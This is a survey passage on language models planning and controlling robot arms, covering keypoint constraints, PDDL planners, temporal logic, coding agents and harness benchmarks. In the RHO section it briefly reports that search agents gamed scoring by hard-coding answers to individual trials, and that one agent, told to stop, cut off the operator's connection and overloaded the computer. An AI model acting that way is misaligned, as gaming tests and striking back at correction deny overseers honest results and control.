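A value map scores the position of a single point, which is awkward when an object's orientation matters. To pour tea, a robot must hold the pot upright with its spout above the cup, then tilt it to a particular angle. *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes such tasks with keypoints, which are numbered points on the surfaces of objects. Vision models propose the points, and the software prints their numbers on the camera image. GPT-4o receives this image and writes Python functions $f(k)$ of the keypoint positions $k$. Each function expresses a constraint, which is satisfied when $f(k)\le 0$.

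To carry a full mug without spilling, for example, one could take a point $k_1$ at the centre of its base and $k_2$ directly above it at the rim, and require

$$f(k)=0.95-\frac{(k_2-k_1)_z}{\lVert k_2-k_1\rVert}\le 0.$$

The fraction is 1 when the mug is upright, so this constraint keeps the mug within about 18 degrees of vertical. GPT-4o writes only the relation, and a tracker supplies the coordinates. Some constraints, like this one, apply throughout a stage, and others apply only at its end. A solver looks for hand poses that satisfy the constraints and avoid collisions, and it updates its answer about ten times a second. If the mug slips out of the gripper, the system detects a broken constraint and returns to an earlier stage.

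ReKep succeeded 44.3% of the time on seven real tasks with ten trials each, including folding a sweater and packing shoes with two arms. With constraints written by people, it succeeded 68.6% of the time, so better constraints would have prevented many of the failures but far from all. The point tracker caused the largest share of failures, because hands and objects often hid the points. VoxPoser, adapted to use GPT-4o and the same cameras, succeeded 10.0% of the time. It had scored 88% on its own tasks, so a success rate on one set of tasks is a poor guide to performance on another.

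ReKep also relied on a grasp detector, and it assumed that a held object moves rigidly with the hand and that the sequence of stages stays fixed. *WorldSketch* (Wang, 2026) tested keypoint constraints with a current model on 30 simulated kitchen tasks. Among the methods that used no robot training, Wang's own system succeeded in 91% of episodes and a coding agent in 33%, while the rest, including keypoint constraints, succeeded in at most 9%. In Wang's system, the model identifies the relevant parts, such as a door and its hinge, depth measurements supply the distances, and a planner chooses the grasp and the motion together. Wang argues that models which write motions or constraints have to reason about exact geometry and contact, which a planner should handle instead. The low scores fit that view, though the keypoint method may also have scored low because it was not designed for these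 kitchens.

### GPT-4 writes the trajectory itself

Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2024) removed the planner as well in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*. When they presented early versions at workshops in 2023, many researchers assumed that language models knew too little about physical movement to choose a robot's path. They used the same prompt for every task, with no worked examples, ready-made motions or trajectory optimiser. The prompt did include general advice, such as to reason step by step and leave room around objects.

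GPT-4 did not receive the camera image. It could query an object detector by name, and the detector returned the position, orientation and size of a box around the object. GPT-4 then described its plan in words and wrote Python code that calculated a dense list of hand poses. Each pose had four numbers, three for position and one for rotation about the vertical axis. Separate commands opened and closed the gripper. The robot followed the list in open loop.

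To draw a circle 10 centimetres wide, centred 30 centimetres in front of the robot's base, the code only has to calculate

$$x=0.05\cos t,\qquad y=0.3+0.05\sin t$$

for many values of $t$. In another version of the experiment, GPT-4 had to write out the coordinates itself. This worked about as well for simple movements, but for circles and five-pointed stars the success rate was 10%, compared with 60% for code. So GPT-4's mathematical knowledge was part of what made the method work.

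This is an early case of direct control on a real arm. GPT-4 chose each point the hand should move to and wrote any function that connected those points. Unlike the models that control arms directly in 2026, it could not look at the scene again during a movement.

Kwon and colleagues tested the robot on 30 everyday tasks, such as shaking a mustard bottle, unplugging a charger and wiping a plate, five times each. The robot could do most of them at least some of the time. They then compared their method with Code as Policies in a simulator, giving both systems the exact positions of objects. Their prompt, which contains no examples, succeeded in 57.3% of runs, and the original Code as Policies prompt, which contains 77, succeeded in 22.0%. Code as Policies was nearly perfect at basic pick-and-place but could not do the more complex tasks at all. Adding 20 examples of harder tasks raised its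 success rate to at most 34.0% on ten tasks the examples didn't cover, compared with 46.0% for the prompt without examples. Ready-made motions and examples helped with familiar tasks but did not carry over well to others.

Every program from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus ran without errors, after corrections where needed, compared with 88% of those from Gemini 1.0 Pro and 36% from Llama 2. A program that runs can still move the gripper to the wrong place. Inaccurate gripper poses caused 48.3% of the failures on the 30 tasks, and mistakes in the sequence of steps caused 25.9%.

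After each attempt, a tracker gave GPT-4 the paths of the objects as lists of numbers, and GPT-4 judged whether the task had succeeded. If it had not, the scene was reset and GPT-4 wrote a new trajectory. When the task was to pick up a bowl, the first trajectory always went to the centre, where there is nothing to hold. In one of the five trials, the third trajectory went to the rim.

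## Should the language model plan, or hand the problem to a planner?

When GPT-4 wrote trajectories for a robot arm, it chose both the order of the steps and the points along the way. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University thought it was a mistake to trust language models even with the order. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) distinguish knowing about actions from assembling them into a plan in which no step interferes with another. They accept that language models know a great deal about actions, but they think people mistake this knowledge for the ability to plan when they read a plan that nobody will carry out, such as one for a wedding.

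They also argued that a language model spends the same time on each word it produces, however hard the question, while a planner needs longer for harder problems. They concluded that the model retrieves something like a plan from its training text instead of searching for one. The model also could not reliably catch its own mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. Its results got worse when it criticised and revised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

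### Blocks under other names

Much of the evidence came from the group's *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests with answers that a program can check. The main set has 600 problems from Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges three to five blocks into given stacks, one block at a time. The prompt explains every action and its restrictions. Another version of the same problems replaces the names of the actions, facts and objects with misleading words or random strings, which makes no difference to a symbolic planner.

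| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 6.8% | – |
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% |

InstructGPT and GPT-4 had one worked example in the prompt, and the other two models had none. Before o1-preview, no model in these tests reached 5% on the disguised problems. Telling GPT-4 what each disguised name stood for raised its score only to 10%. The disguise changed only the names, so these models must have depended heavily on familiar words.

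The group still wanted planning systems to use language models. In its LLM-Modulo framework, the model guesses and other programs check:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. Several critics examine the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct. For problems in PDDL, the common planning notation, one such critic is VAL, a program that checks whether a plan is valid. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can be language models themselves.
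3. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt. An objection can simply ask for another attempt, list every fault or suggest a repair.
4. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept a plan.

Any plan that passes the critics is correct according to their model of the world, but the loop succeeds only if the language model eventually proposes a correct plan. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the success rate rose to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. It reached only about 10% on disguised Blocksworld, because the model generated few plausible plans.

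### Models that reason before they answer

OpenAI designed o1-preview, released in September 2024, to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Such a model can write more when a problem is harder, which weakens the argument from constant time per word. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within a week of its release and found a large improvement but clear limits. It solved 37.3% of the problems when the names were random strings, and 23.6% of 110 larger problems that had ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per hundred problems, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

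*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) used o1 to propose plans inside LLM-Modulo. Its proposals were better than earlier models' but still sometimes wrong, and checking them improved the results further. Others disputed that models needed outside checkers. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reported that a new prompting method, without outside checkers, let models outperform earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks.

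Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) later ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, using 360 new tasks they generated from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The language models received the PDDL files and could not use tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The results below include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026.

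| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the disguised domains from their structure, so it may have benefited from similar problems in its training data. But in the four domains it never identified, it lost only 7 of 141 tasks when the names were disguised, which is hard to explain by memory. Gemini did not beat the planner in every domain. In Rovers, for example, it solved 16 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

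The effect of names varies between models and methods. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), models that wrote planning programs sometimes did better with meaningless symbols, such as "(p2 o1 o3)", than with ordinary names, such as "(at dog kitchen)". But in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), renaming every predicate reduced the share of valid Blocksworld plans from 67.5% to 40.0%. Even 67.5% is well below o1-preview's 2024 score on small Blocksworld problems, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

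Language models can now plan, at least for tasks that someone has already described in PDDL, but they still can't guarantee that their plans are valid. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to identify the 245 valid plans among Gemini's 360 answers, and a robot without such a checker could not tell which answers to trust. Classical planners are also still far better when the task requires the shortest plan, and they use far less computing power.

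### Writing the problem file

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of writing a robot's PDDL files between a person and GPT-4. A human expert writes the domain file, which contains the predicates and the actions with their preconditions and effects. GPT-4 receives an English description of a particular problem and one worked example, and writes the problem file, which lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. Fast Downward then finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates it into English.

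For the block and the bowl, the domain file could contain the four STRIPS operators from the early planning example. The problem file would be short:

```
(:objects block mug)
(:init (on-table block) (in-bowl mug) (hand-empty))
(:goal (in-bowl block))
```

The planner returns the same four-step plan as before. GPT-4 only has to record that the mug is in the bowl, and the planner works out that the mug is in the way.

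Liu and colleagues tested the method on 20 tasks from each of seven domains. Given a worked example, GPT-4 planned 24 of the 140 tasks correctly by itself, and the hybrid solved 97. In Barman, where a robot mixes cocktails, GPT-4 alone solved no tasks because its plans left out cleaning glasses before reusing them, while the hybrid solved all 20. In Floortile, where robots paint patterns on tiles, neither method solved any. Most of the hybrid's failures came from faulty problem files, such as one that left out which tiles were connected. Without the worked example, the hybrid solved none of the tasks.

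### A valid plan for the wrong problem

Suppose the user says, "Empty the bowl, then put the red block in it." A careless translation might give the goal as `(bowl-empty)`. The planner would return a single step, taking the mug out, and the robot would stop with the mug in its hand. VAL would approve the plan because it achieves the goal in the file. If `(in-bowl block)` were added to the goal, no plan would exist, because the goal describes one final state and the bowl cannot be empty and hold the block at once. The correct translation is `(in-bowl block)` alone, which leaves the emptying to the planner.

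A missing predicate causes a different failure. Suppose the bowl has a lid, but the domain file has no fact for "the lid is on" and no action for removing it. Even a perfect translator could not describe the situation. The planner would produce a valid plan, and the robot would set the block down on the lid. If the user asked the robot only to remove the lid, the model could not write the goal. *TANDEM* (2026), which combines task-and-motion planning with demonstrations collected as needed, gives the similar example of a closed box, where the basic predicates may not describe whether the lid is open and the pick-and-place controllers cannot open it.

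The initial facts can also be wrong, or become wrong while the robot works. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model checks each action's preconditions beforehand and its effects afterwards. The model answers several versions of the same question, such as whether the cup is on the table. If the answers disagree, the robot moves to get a better view. If a fact turns out to be false, the system corrects it and the planner replans, much as Shakey did with hand-written checks. In 100 trials on a real mobile robot, the method succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 76% and 69% for two earlier systems. The method would detect the mug if the domain file made an empty bowl a precondition, but it cannot check for a lid that the file does not mention.

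### Writing rules about time

Temporal logic can express an instruction like "empty the bowl, then put the block in it" directly, because its formulas describe a whole sequence of states. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *AutoTAMP*, had GPT-4 write formulas in signal temporal logic, which also handles deadlines. In this notation, $\mathbf F_{[a,b]}$ means "at some time between $a$ and $b$", $\mathbf G_{[a,b]}$ means "throughout that time" and $\mathbf U$ means "until". If a robot has 60 seconds to reach a goal and must fetch a key before going through a door, the formula could be

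$$\mathbf F_{[0,60]}\,\text{goal}\ \wedge\ \big(\neg\text{door}\ \mathbf U_{[0,60]}\ \text{key}\big).$$

A simple program checks the formula's grammar and returns any errors to GPT-4. A planner then looks for a path that satisfies the formula, choosing the order of the stops and the route together. GPT-4 receives a list of the places and times on that path and rewrites the formula if it judges that they don't match the original instruction.

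| Task in a simulated two-dimensional world | GPT-4 plans the steps, with feedback | GPT-4 writes the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Move around a house | 92.0% | 82.5% |
| The same, with a strict time limit | 49.0% | 82.0% |
| Collect keys to pass through doors | 0.0% | 87.7% |

Translation errors made the formula the worse choice on the easy task, where the robot could move directly between any two positions. On the task with keys, the grammar check raised success from 42.7% to 70.0%, and GPT-4's comparison of the path with the instruction raised it to 87.7%. The planner had already ensured that the path obeyed the formula, so GPT-4 only had to compare a list of places and times with a few sentences. The result therefore may not conflict with the finding that models cannot check their own work. All the tasks involved moving around a flat map, so they do not show how well the method would work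 for grasping.

Quartey, Rosen and colleagues took a similar approach in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, using a mobile robot in real buildings. Their system, LIMP, translates instructions into linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not clock time. Fixed rules turn the structure of the formula back into English, so a user can correct a misunderstanding before the robot moves. Vision models then find the objects the instruction mentions, and a planner treats any forbidden areas as obstacles.

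LIMP produced successful plans for 79% of 39 instructions that combined spatial descriptions with rules about order. Versions of SayCan and Code as Policies with the same language model, object finder and path planner each did so for 38%. But on 25 loosely worded requests, such as one from a user who likes fruit and wants "something I would like" on the sofa, the SayCan version succeeded 96% of the time and LIMP 76%. LIMP's translation step was not designed to work out what such a user might want.

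### Proposing skills and testing the geometry

Text2Motion, by Lin and colleagues, leaves the choice of skills to the language model and uses a separate geometric planner to check whether the robot can carry them out one after another. The model first translates the instruction into goal predicates, such as two particular boxes being under a rack. It then proposes several complete sequences of skills, and the planner tests each one. If any reach the goal, the system picks the one most likely to succeed. Otherwise the model suggests a few next skills, and the system adds the best one to the plan and tries again to complete it. The robot does not move until the predicted result satisfies the goal.

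The team tested the two ways of searching separately. In three of the six tasks, the scene description left out facts that mattered, such as that a box was out of reach and the robot would need a hook. Proposing only complete sequences produced no plan in 80% of these runs. Building the plan one skill at a time produced one in over 90% and solved 40–60% of the tasks. On the other three tasks, complete sequences did as well or slightly better, because the system could choose among several. The model's suggestions were useful in both cases, but the harder tasks required geometric checks during the search, as in conventional task-and-motion planning.

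### When the model writes the domain too

People still have to write the domain file for LLM+P, and Text2Motion needs trained skills and a program to test each predicate. Several projects try to automate this work. *PDDL-ART* (2026) uses vision-language models to derive predicates and actions from demonstrations. *UniDomain* (2025) combines 40 small domains learned from recordings of robots into a larger one. In one example, a robot must move corn from a pot to a bowl and wipe the table. The ten-step plan starts by taking the lid off the pot, although the instruction does not mention a lid. A predicate from someone else's demonstration can therefore fill a gap like the one in the example of the lid on the bowl.

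The best-tested recent work drops the domain file. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a description of a type of task, access to a simulator and $20 worth of model use, but no predicates, operators, samplers or skills. Each agent had to write a program that could solve new instances of the task, with different numbers and arrangements of objects. The team then froze each program and ran it on 100 unseen instances without a language model. Across 28 simulated environments, they tested 980 programs in 98,000 runs, counting those from simpler program-writing methods.

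| Environments | Hand-engineered planner | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Code, Opus 5 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 with a planner available | 47% | 56% | 82% | 95% |
| PDDLStream: packing | 54% | 81% | 99% | 100% |
| PDDLStream: blocked objects | 74% | 75% | 38% | 99% |
| PDDLStream: rovers | 30% | 78% | 98% | 100% |

In the last three rows, the planner is PDDLStream. Some of the agents' programs do what the mug example requires, identifying what blocks the way to the goal and planning how to move it. Others adapt a fixed sequence of movements to each instance without searching. The agents needed to test their programs in the simulator. When Opus 5 had to write a program in one attempt, it scored about zero in 17 of the 28 environments, even though it could read the simulator's source code.

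The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could practise on the same kind of task beforehand, while the planners had to solve each instance from scratch within 60 seconds. A robot that does one kind of job repeatedly would have the same advantage. But every program received the exact state of the world, so the experiment did not test perception. The programs also lack PDDLStream's guarantees. Even Astra's programs succeeded only 14% of the time at scooping and pouring in three dimensions, and 3% in the simpler of two sweeping tasks.

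### Choosing a design

Letting the model plan directly suits short or loosely worded requests when mistakes do little harm. If a PDDL domain already exists, a checker is easy to add and catches every plan that breaks the domain's rules. Giving a problem file to a classical planner is better for a workplace where the objects and actions rarely change, especially if the robot needs the shortest plan. Temporal logic is worth the risk of translation errors when an instruction contains deadlines, prohibitions or a required order. LIMP's English summary gives the user a chance to catch those errors.

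Text2Motion's approach suits a robot that already has reliable skills but works in tight spaces, where an early grasp can make a later step fail. A coding agent is the strongest choice when an accurate simulator exists and the same kind of task will recur often enough to justify the development work. Both conditions are usually missing when a robot gets a single request in an unfamiliar kitchen.

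## How much of a robot agent's success comes from its harness?

In 2022, a Code as Policies program ran once, and the model got no feedback on the result. The harnesses of 2026 return error messages and new camera images to the model, let it rewrite its code during a task, and often save useful functions for later. Several teams have compared harnesses while keeping the model the same. In their main comparisons, the better harness raised success rates by 30 to 55 percentage points. Some of that gain came from tools that people had helped tailor to one task, so it may not carry over to a new one.

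### From one program to a working session

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, connected the agent shell Codex to a real six-jointed arm and used GPT-6 Astra as the model. Their robot interface has seven commands, four for information and three for moving the arm or the gripper, and no function for picking anything up. The agent writes whatever else it needs during the task. In one test it had to join eight parts into four pairs, as a person had done in a video, with a written guide to the video as extra help. It worked in a loop:

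1. It requests images from a camera above the table and another on the wrist, and the software saves them as files.
2. It writes and runs a program that turns image points and depth measurements into positions.
3. It sends the arm to a position, and the interface reports how far the hand ended up from the target.
4. It looks again and revises its estimate, its code or its plan.

In one run, a tube fell over when the gripper released it. The agent picked it up again at a 15-degree tilt, lowered it upright, and withdrew the gripper to check that the tube stayed standing. In another run, the agent wrote a program that fitted a plane to the surface of a pin in the gripper, calculated the tip's position, and corrected the angle for the insertion. Two of the four pairs had less than a millimetre of clearance around the shaft.

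The robot assembled all four pairs in eight of ten trials. A successful trial took 37 minutes on average and cost $16.62 in model use. A robot agent's slowness comes partly from its harness. A faster version of this harness lets the agent submit several steps at once and stops the sequence if a measurement or movement fails. With that version and the same model, the robot succeeded in all five trials, averaging 7.6 minutes and $3.82 per trial.

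Jia and colleagues also compared their agent with two systems that build a program beforehand and then leave it unchanged. All three used Astra and the same robot software.

| Task on the real arm | Agent decides during the task | ASPIRE, fixed program | Graph-as-Policy, fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of parts | 5/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| Four pairs of parts | 8/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Pyramid of blocks | 10/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |

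ASPIRE's programs had passed 70 of 75 tests in simulation, and the team also refined them on the real arm. They still failed when the parts were in different positions or a movement went slightly wrong. However, the team had to adapt both rival systems to its own arm, and the systems' designers might have got better results from them.

After each run, the agent also saved grasp settings, corrections and reusable programs in documents for the next run. Building the pyramid took 17.8% less time with notes from four earlier runs than with none. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assembled two pairs of parts more often with Astra's notes than without them.

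### Searching for a program in advance

A fixed program can do much better if the search for it is long enough. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, spend nearly all the model use before the robot starts work. Their method keeps a pool of candidate programs, each a folder of several files, and improves them like this:

1. It picks a program from the pool.
2. A coding agent edits it, runs it in a simulator, and reads the error messages and written descriptions of what changed in the scene.
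3. The new version goes on to full testing if it does better than its parent on a small sample of tasks.
4. The pool keeps every program that is the best so far on at least one test case, even if it does badly on the others.
5. At the end, the robot gets the program with the highest average score, which then runs without a language model writing or correcting code.

The fourth step keeps the search from following one promising line into a dead end. In the main experiment, 200 rounds of editing with GPT-5.5 cost $2,821, and the final program succeeded in 70.0% of trials on seven simulated tasks. A single editing session with the same model and no length limit cost $3.19 and produced a program that succeeded in 30.0% of trials.

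Some of the agents in the search raised their scores by writing the answers to individual trials into the code. When the researchers told one agent to stop doing this, it cut off the operator's connection and overloaded the computer. The team then separated the agents from the scoring software rather than relying on instructions alone.

### What happens without ready-made functions

The seven tasks come from CaP-X, which Fu and colleagues published in March 2026. They wanted to know how much of the success of earlier robot programs came from the model and how much from the people who wrote the functions it used. They tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, under eight conditions, or tiers, with 100 trials per task in each. The tasks were lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, restacking cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms,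 and passing an object from one arm to the other.

| Tier | Attempts | Functions | Information the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | One | High-level | Exact object positions from the simulator |
| S2 | One | High-level | Positions estimated from camera data |
| S3 | One | Low-level | Documentation with usage examples |
| S4 | One | Low-level | Documentation without examples |
| M1 | Several | High-level | Printed output and error messages |
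| M2 | Several | High-level | The same, plus camera images |
| M3 | Several | High-level | The same as M1, plus written descriptions of the scene |
| M4 | Several | Low-level | The same as M3, plus usage examples |

A high-level function can return a suitable grasp for "red cube". With low-level functions, the model has to find the cube's outline in the image, discard bad depth readings, convert the rest into points in the robot's coordinates, choose among possible grasps and call inverse kinematics. Human programmers use the same low-level functions when they write robot software.

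Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. Crashes explain only part of the decline, so many programs must have run but done the wrong thing. Usage examples helped almost every model. Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote their own scripts with the same functions and reached 88.5% on average. No model matched them in a single attempt at S4. However, the people could run and debug their scripts before the test, so part of the gap comes from practice.

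High-level functions also limit what a program can do. In the spill task, models with low-level functions often wrote backup plans for perception. One program prompted a vision model to point at the "brown spill", then at the "stain" if that failed, and then at the "brown liquid". A program can't do this with a ready-made function that only returns an object's position.

### Feedback in words and in pictures

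Error messages and printed output improved the results of most models. A model that could not see the scene often had its program print the positions of objects, then used the numbers to judge whether one cube was on top of another.

Adding camera images made the results worse than text alone. Fu and colleagues suspect that models had rarely trained on code together with pictures of physical tasks. Having a separate vision-language model put the images into words worked much better. It described the scene at the start, then described what had changed after each program and judged whether the task was complete. With these descriptions and several attempts, Gemini 3 Pro did better using low-level functions than it had in one attempt using high-level ones, and about as well as with high-level functions and the same feedback. Feedback therefore recovered much of the performance the model had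 lost without high-level functions.

The finding about images applies to the models of early 2026. Astra reads camera images directly in Agent as Policy, with good results.

The restacking task resembles the problem of the mug in the bowl. When models had one attempt and no visual information, their code did not check how the cubes were arranged before moving them, and it failed. On a real arm, Fu and colleagues asked for a blue cube to be placed on a yellow one. The blue cube was at the bottom of a tower, with the yellow cube on it and a green one on top, which the request did not mention. The vision-language model's description included both obstructions and a suggestion to remove the upper cubes first, and the coding model then wrote a program that did so. Some of the apparent planning by the coding model therefore came from the vision-language model, which is part of the harness.

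### CaP-Agent0

Fu and colleagues combined the most useful kinds of help in CaP-Agent0. Its model receives the written scene descriptions and uses low-level functions, along with a library of nine functions that models wrote. To build the library, the team extracted the functions defined in the successful S3 programs of all 12 models and had Gemini 3 Pro pick those that recurred and would be useful for many tasks. One of the nine functions selects grasps from above, which are usually safer on a table than grasps from the side.

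Finally, CaP-Agent0 generates nine candidate programs at each turn, either all from one model or three each from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and then combines them with another model call. Programs from a single query tended to include a backup for a failed grasp only after a grasp had failed, whereas the combined programs often included one from the start.

The system did about as well as the human scripts, or better, on four of the seven tasks. It can make up to 66 model calls in one trial, according to Elmaaroufi and colleagues, who report that its success rate falls from 68.3% to 24.0% with one attempt and no scene descriptions. Their own method reaches a similar average without any calls during the trial, but the two approaches succeed at different things:

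| Successes in 100 trials | CaP-Agent0, several attempts | RHO, fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 97 | 98 |
| Stack cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Restack cubes | 89 | 54 |
| Insert a peg | 0 | 1 |
| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Lift with two arms | 74 | 53 |
| Pass from arm to arm | 20 | 86 |
| Average | 68.3 | 70.0 |

RHO's average is slightly higher only because of one task, passing an object between arms. Without that task, CaP-Agent0 leads by 9 points. Its feedback seems to help most when the robot must first find out how objects are arranged, as in restacking.

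RHO had already practised on 10 of the 100 starting arrangements for each task, and CaP-Agent0's library came from earlier programs for the same seven tasks. LIBERO-PRO is a harder test of transfer because it swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction so that the robot must handle a different object. After practising on the original versions of the tasks, RHO succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 trials, compared with 18.2% for CaP-Agent0.

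### Separating the tools from the decisions

When an agent has better tools and also makes decisions between tool calls, either could explain its success. In September 2026, Ge, Zhou and colleagues tested the two separately in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, using a harness called URAI. A programming agent, usually Claude Fable 5.1, writes the tools in advance with guidance from a person. A second model, the execution agent, then does the task with these tools but cannot change them.

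The execution agent has 13 tools for jobs such as picking and placing, pouring, and pressing a button. To move an object, it chooses a tool and selects points in the camera image. One pick-and-place call covers the approach, grasp, transfer, release and retreat. The software plans all five steps before the arm moves, and rejects the call if any step is impossible. It also rejects a call based on an image taken before the last movement, so the agent has to get a new image after each movement.

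Four models tried five simulated tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark. In the comparison condition, they controlled the arms directly by setting the fingertips' position and orientation and opening or closing the gripper.

| Execution agent | Direct control | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 60% |
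| Average | 18% | 53% |

The tools raised the average by 35 points and reduced the difference between the best and worst model from 24 points to 12. DeepSeek with tools did better than Opus without them.

Ge and colleagues also tested Astra and Opus in a condition closer to the original Code as Policies. The model could inspect the scene, measure depths and test tool calls without moving the arm. It then wrote one program, which ran without further input from the model. The program used the same tools as before and could take new measurements and choose between branches.

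| Astra and Opus, average | Direct control | Tools, program written in advance | Tools, model decides after each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five tasks | 24% | 24% | 56% |
| Without Swap Blocks | 30% | 27.5% | 47.5% |

With a program written in advance, the tools gave these two models no advantage over direct control. The models improved only when they could see the result of each call before choosing the next. Both tool conditions used the same tools, so this is the study's clearest evidence that repeated decisions matter.

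### Where the 35 points come from

The overall 35-point gain is harder to interpret because it came mostly from two tasks. Each task has 20 episodes per condition, five for each model.

| Task | Direct control | With the tools | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap Blocks | 0/20 | 19/20 | 19 points |
| Pour balls into a vase | 0/20 | 11/20 | 11 points |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 2/20 | 7/20 | 5 points |
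| Stack blocks | 12/20 | 13/20 | 1 point |
| Fold clothes | 4/20 | 3/20 | −1 point |

In Swap Blocks, two blocks must swap places using an empty mat, and the robot must press a button after every move. The tools for this task combine a ready-made procedure for placing a block on a mat with pressing the button, so they do part of the task itself as well as handling the details of the movement. Ge and colleagues note that this makes the comparison with direct control less clean. When Swap Blocks is excluded, direct control averages 22.5% and the agent with tools averages 42.5%. That difference is still unlikely to be chance. In 21 matched pairs of episodes only the agent with tools succeeded, and in 5 only the agent without them did.

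The next largest contribution also involves a special tool. After a first round with the general pouring tool, the team had Claude Opus 5.5 write one specifically for pouring balls, using separate arrangements of the scene to develop it. The team then reran all the tool-based episodes for that task. With both tasks excluded, direct control succeeded in 18 of 60 episodes (30%) and the tools in 23 (38%). Writing a tool for a job is a legitimate way for a harness to help, but a robot given a new job would have to wait for someone to write one.

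The samples are also small. Each model's average comes from 25 episodes, so a single episode changes it by four points. The spread narrows from 24 points to 12, or from six episodes to three. Without Swap Blocks, it narrows from 30 points to 20.

Three of the four models also finished an episode 1.3 to 1.5 times faster with tools because they made far fewer calls. Astra averaged 5.6 movement calls per episode, compared with 21.0 under direct control. DeepSeek saved only about 5% of its time, partly because it spent more of the episode observing. Ge and colleagues did not measure how much time and model use went into writing the tools. For a job the robot does only a few times, that work could cancel the savings.

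A person who used the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes, while the best model succeeded in 15. The tools were therefore good enough for most of these tasks, but the models often used them badly. When folding clothes, for example, Astra and Opus usually failed because they first tried to pinch the tip of a sleeve, and the fingers closed on nothing.

### Measurements for a weaker model

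Choosing a point in an image is difficult partly because a flat picture does not give distances. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-Harness K1*, gave models tools for measuring the scene. One finds a named object and marks its outline. Others measure depth, keep track of marked points after a movement, and suggest how the gripper could grasp an object. For a point in the image with coordinates $(u,v)$ and depth $d$, the software computes the position in space as

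$$x=T\big(d\,K^{-1}(u,v,1)^{\top}\big),$$

where $K$ describes the camera's optics and $T$ converts from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. The model receives the result as text and as marks drawn on the camera image. It still chooses every movement itself.

Li and colleagues tested the tools with Astra and with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper Google model, on 60 matched cases from LIBERO-PRO.

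| Model | Images only | With measuring tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.7% | 71.7% | 55.0 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3% | 93.3% | 30.0 points |
| Astra's lead | 46.6 points | 21.6 points | |

Gemini with the tools did better than Astra without them, but by only five cases out of 60. Without the tools, Gemini had often identified the right objects but could not position the gripper. In one episode it named the correct bowl and plate, then made six attempts to centre the gripper above the bowl, moving it back and forth over a range of 14 centimetres.

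The table also shows why no single percentage can describe the harness's share of success. The tools added 55 points for Gemini and 30 for Astra. Switching from Gemini to Astra added about 47 points without the tools and 22 with them. The model and the harness partly compensated for each other's weaknesses, so improving one helped less when the other was already good.

Besides better software, K1 received exact depth and camera data from the simulator, which the other condition lacked. In a small test on a real arm with two depth cameras, Gemini completed eight of nine trials with the tools and one of nine without. In one of the successful trials, people helped by reviewing whether the task was complete and explaining the gripper's units, so the test does not establish how well the system works unaided.

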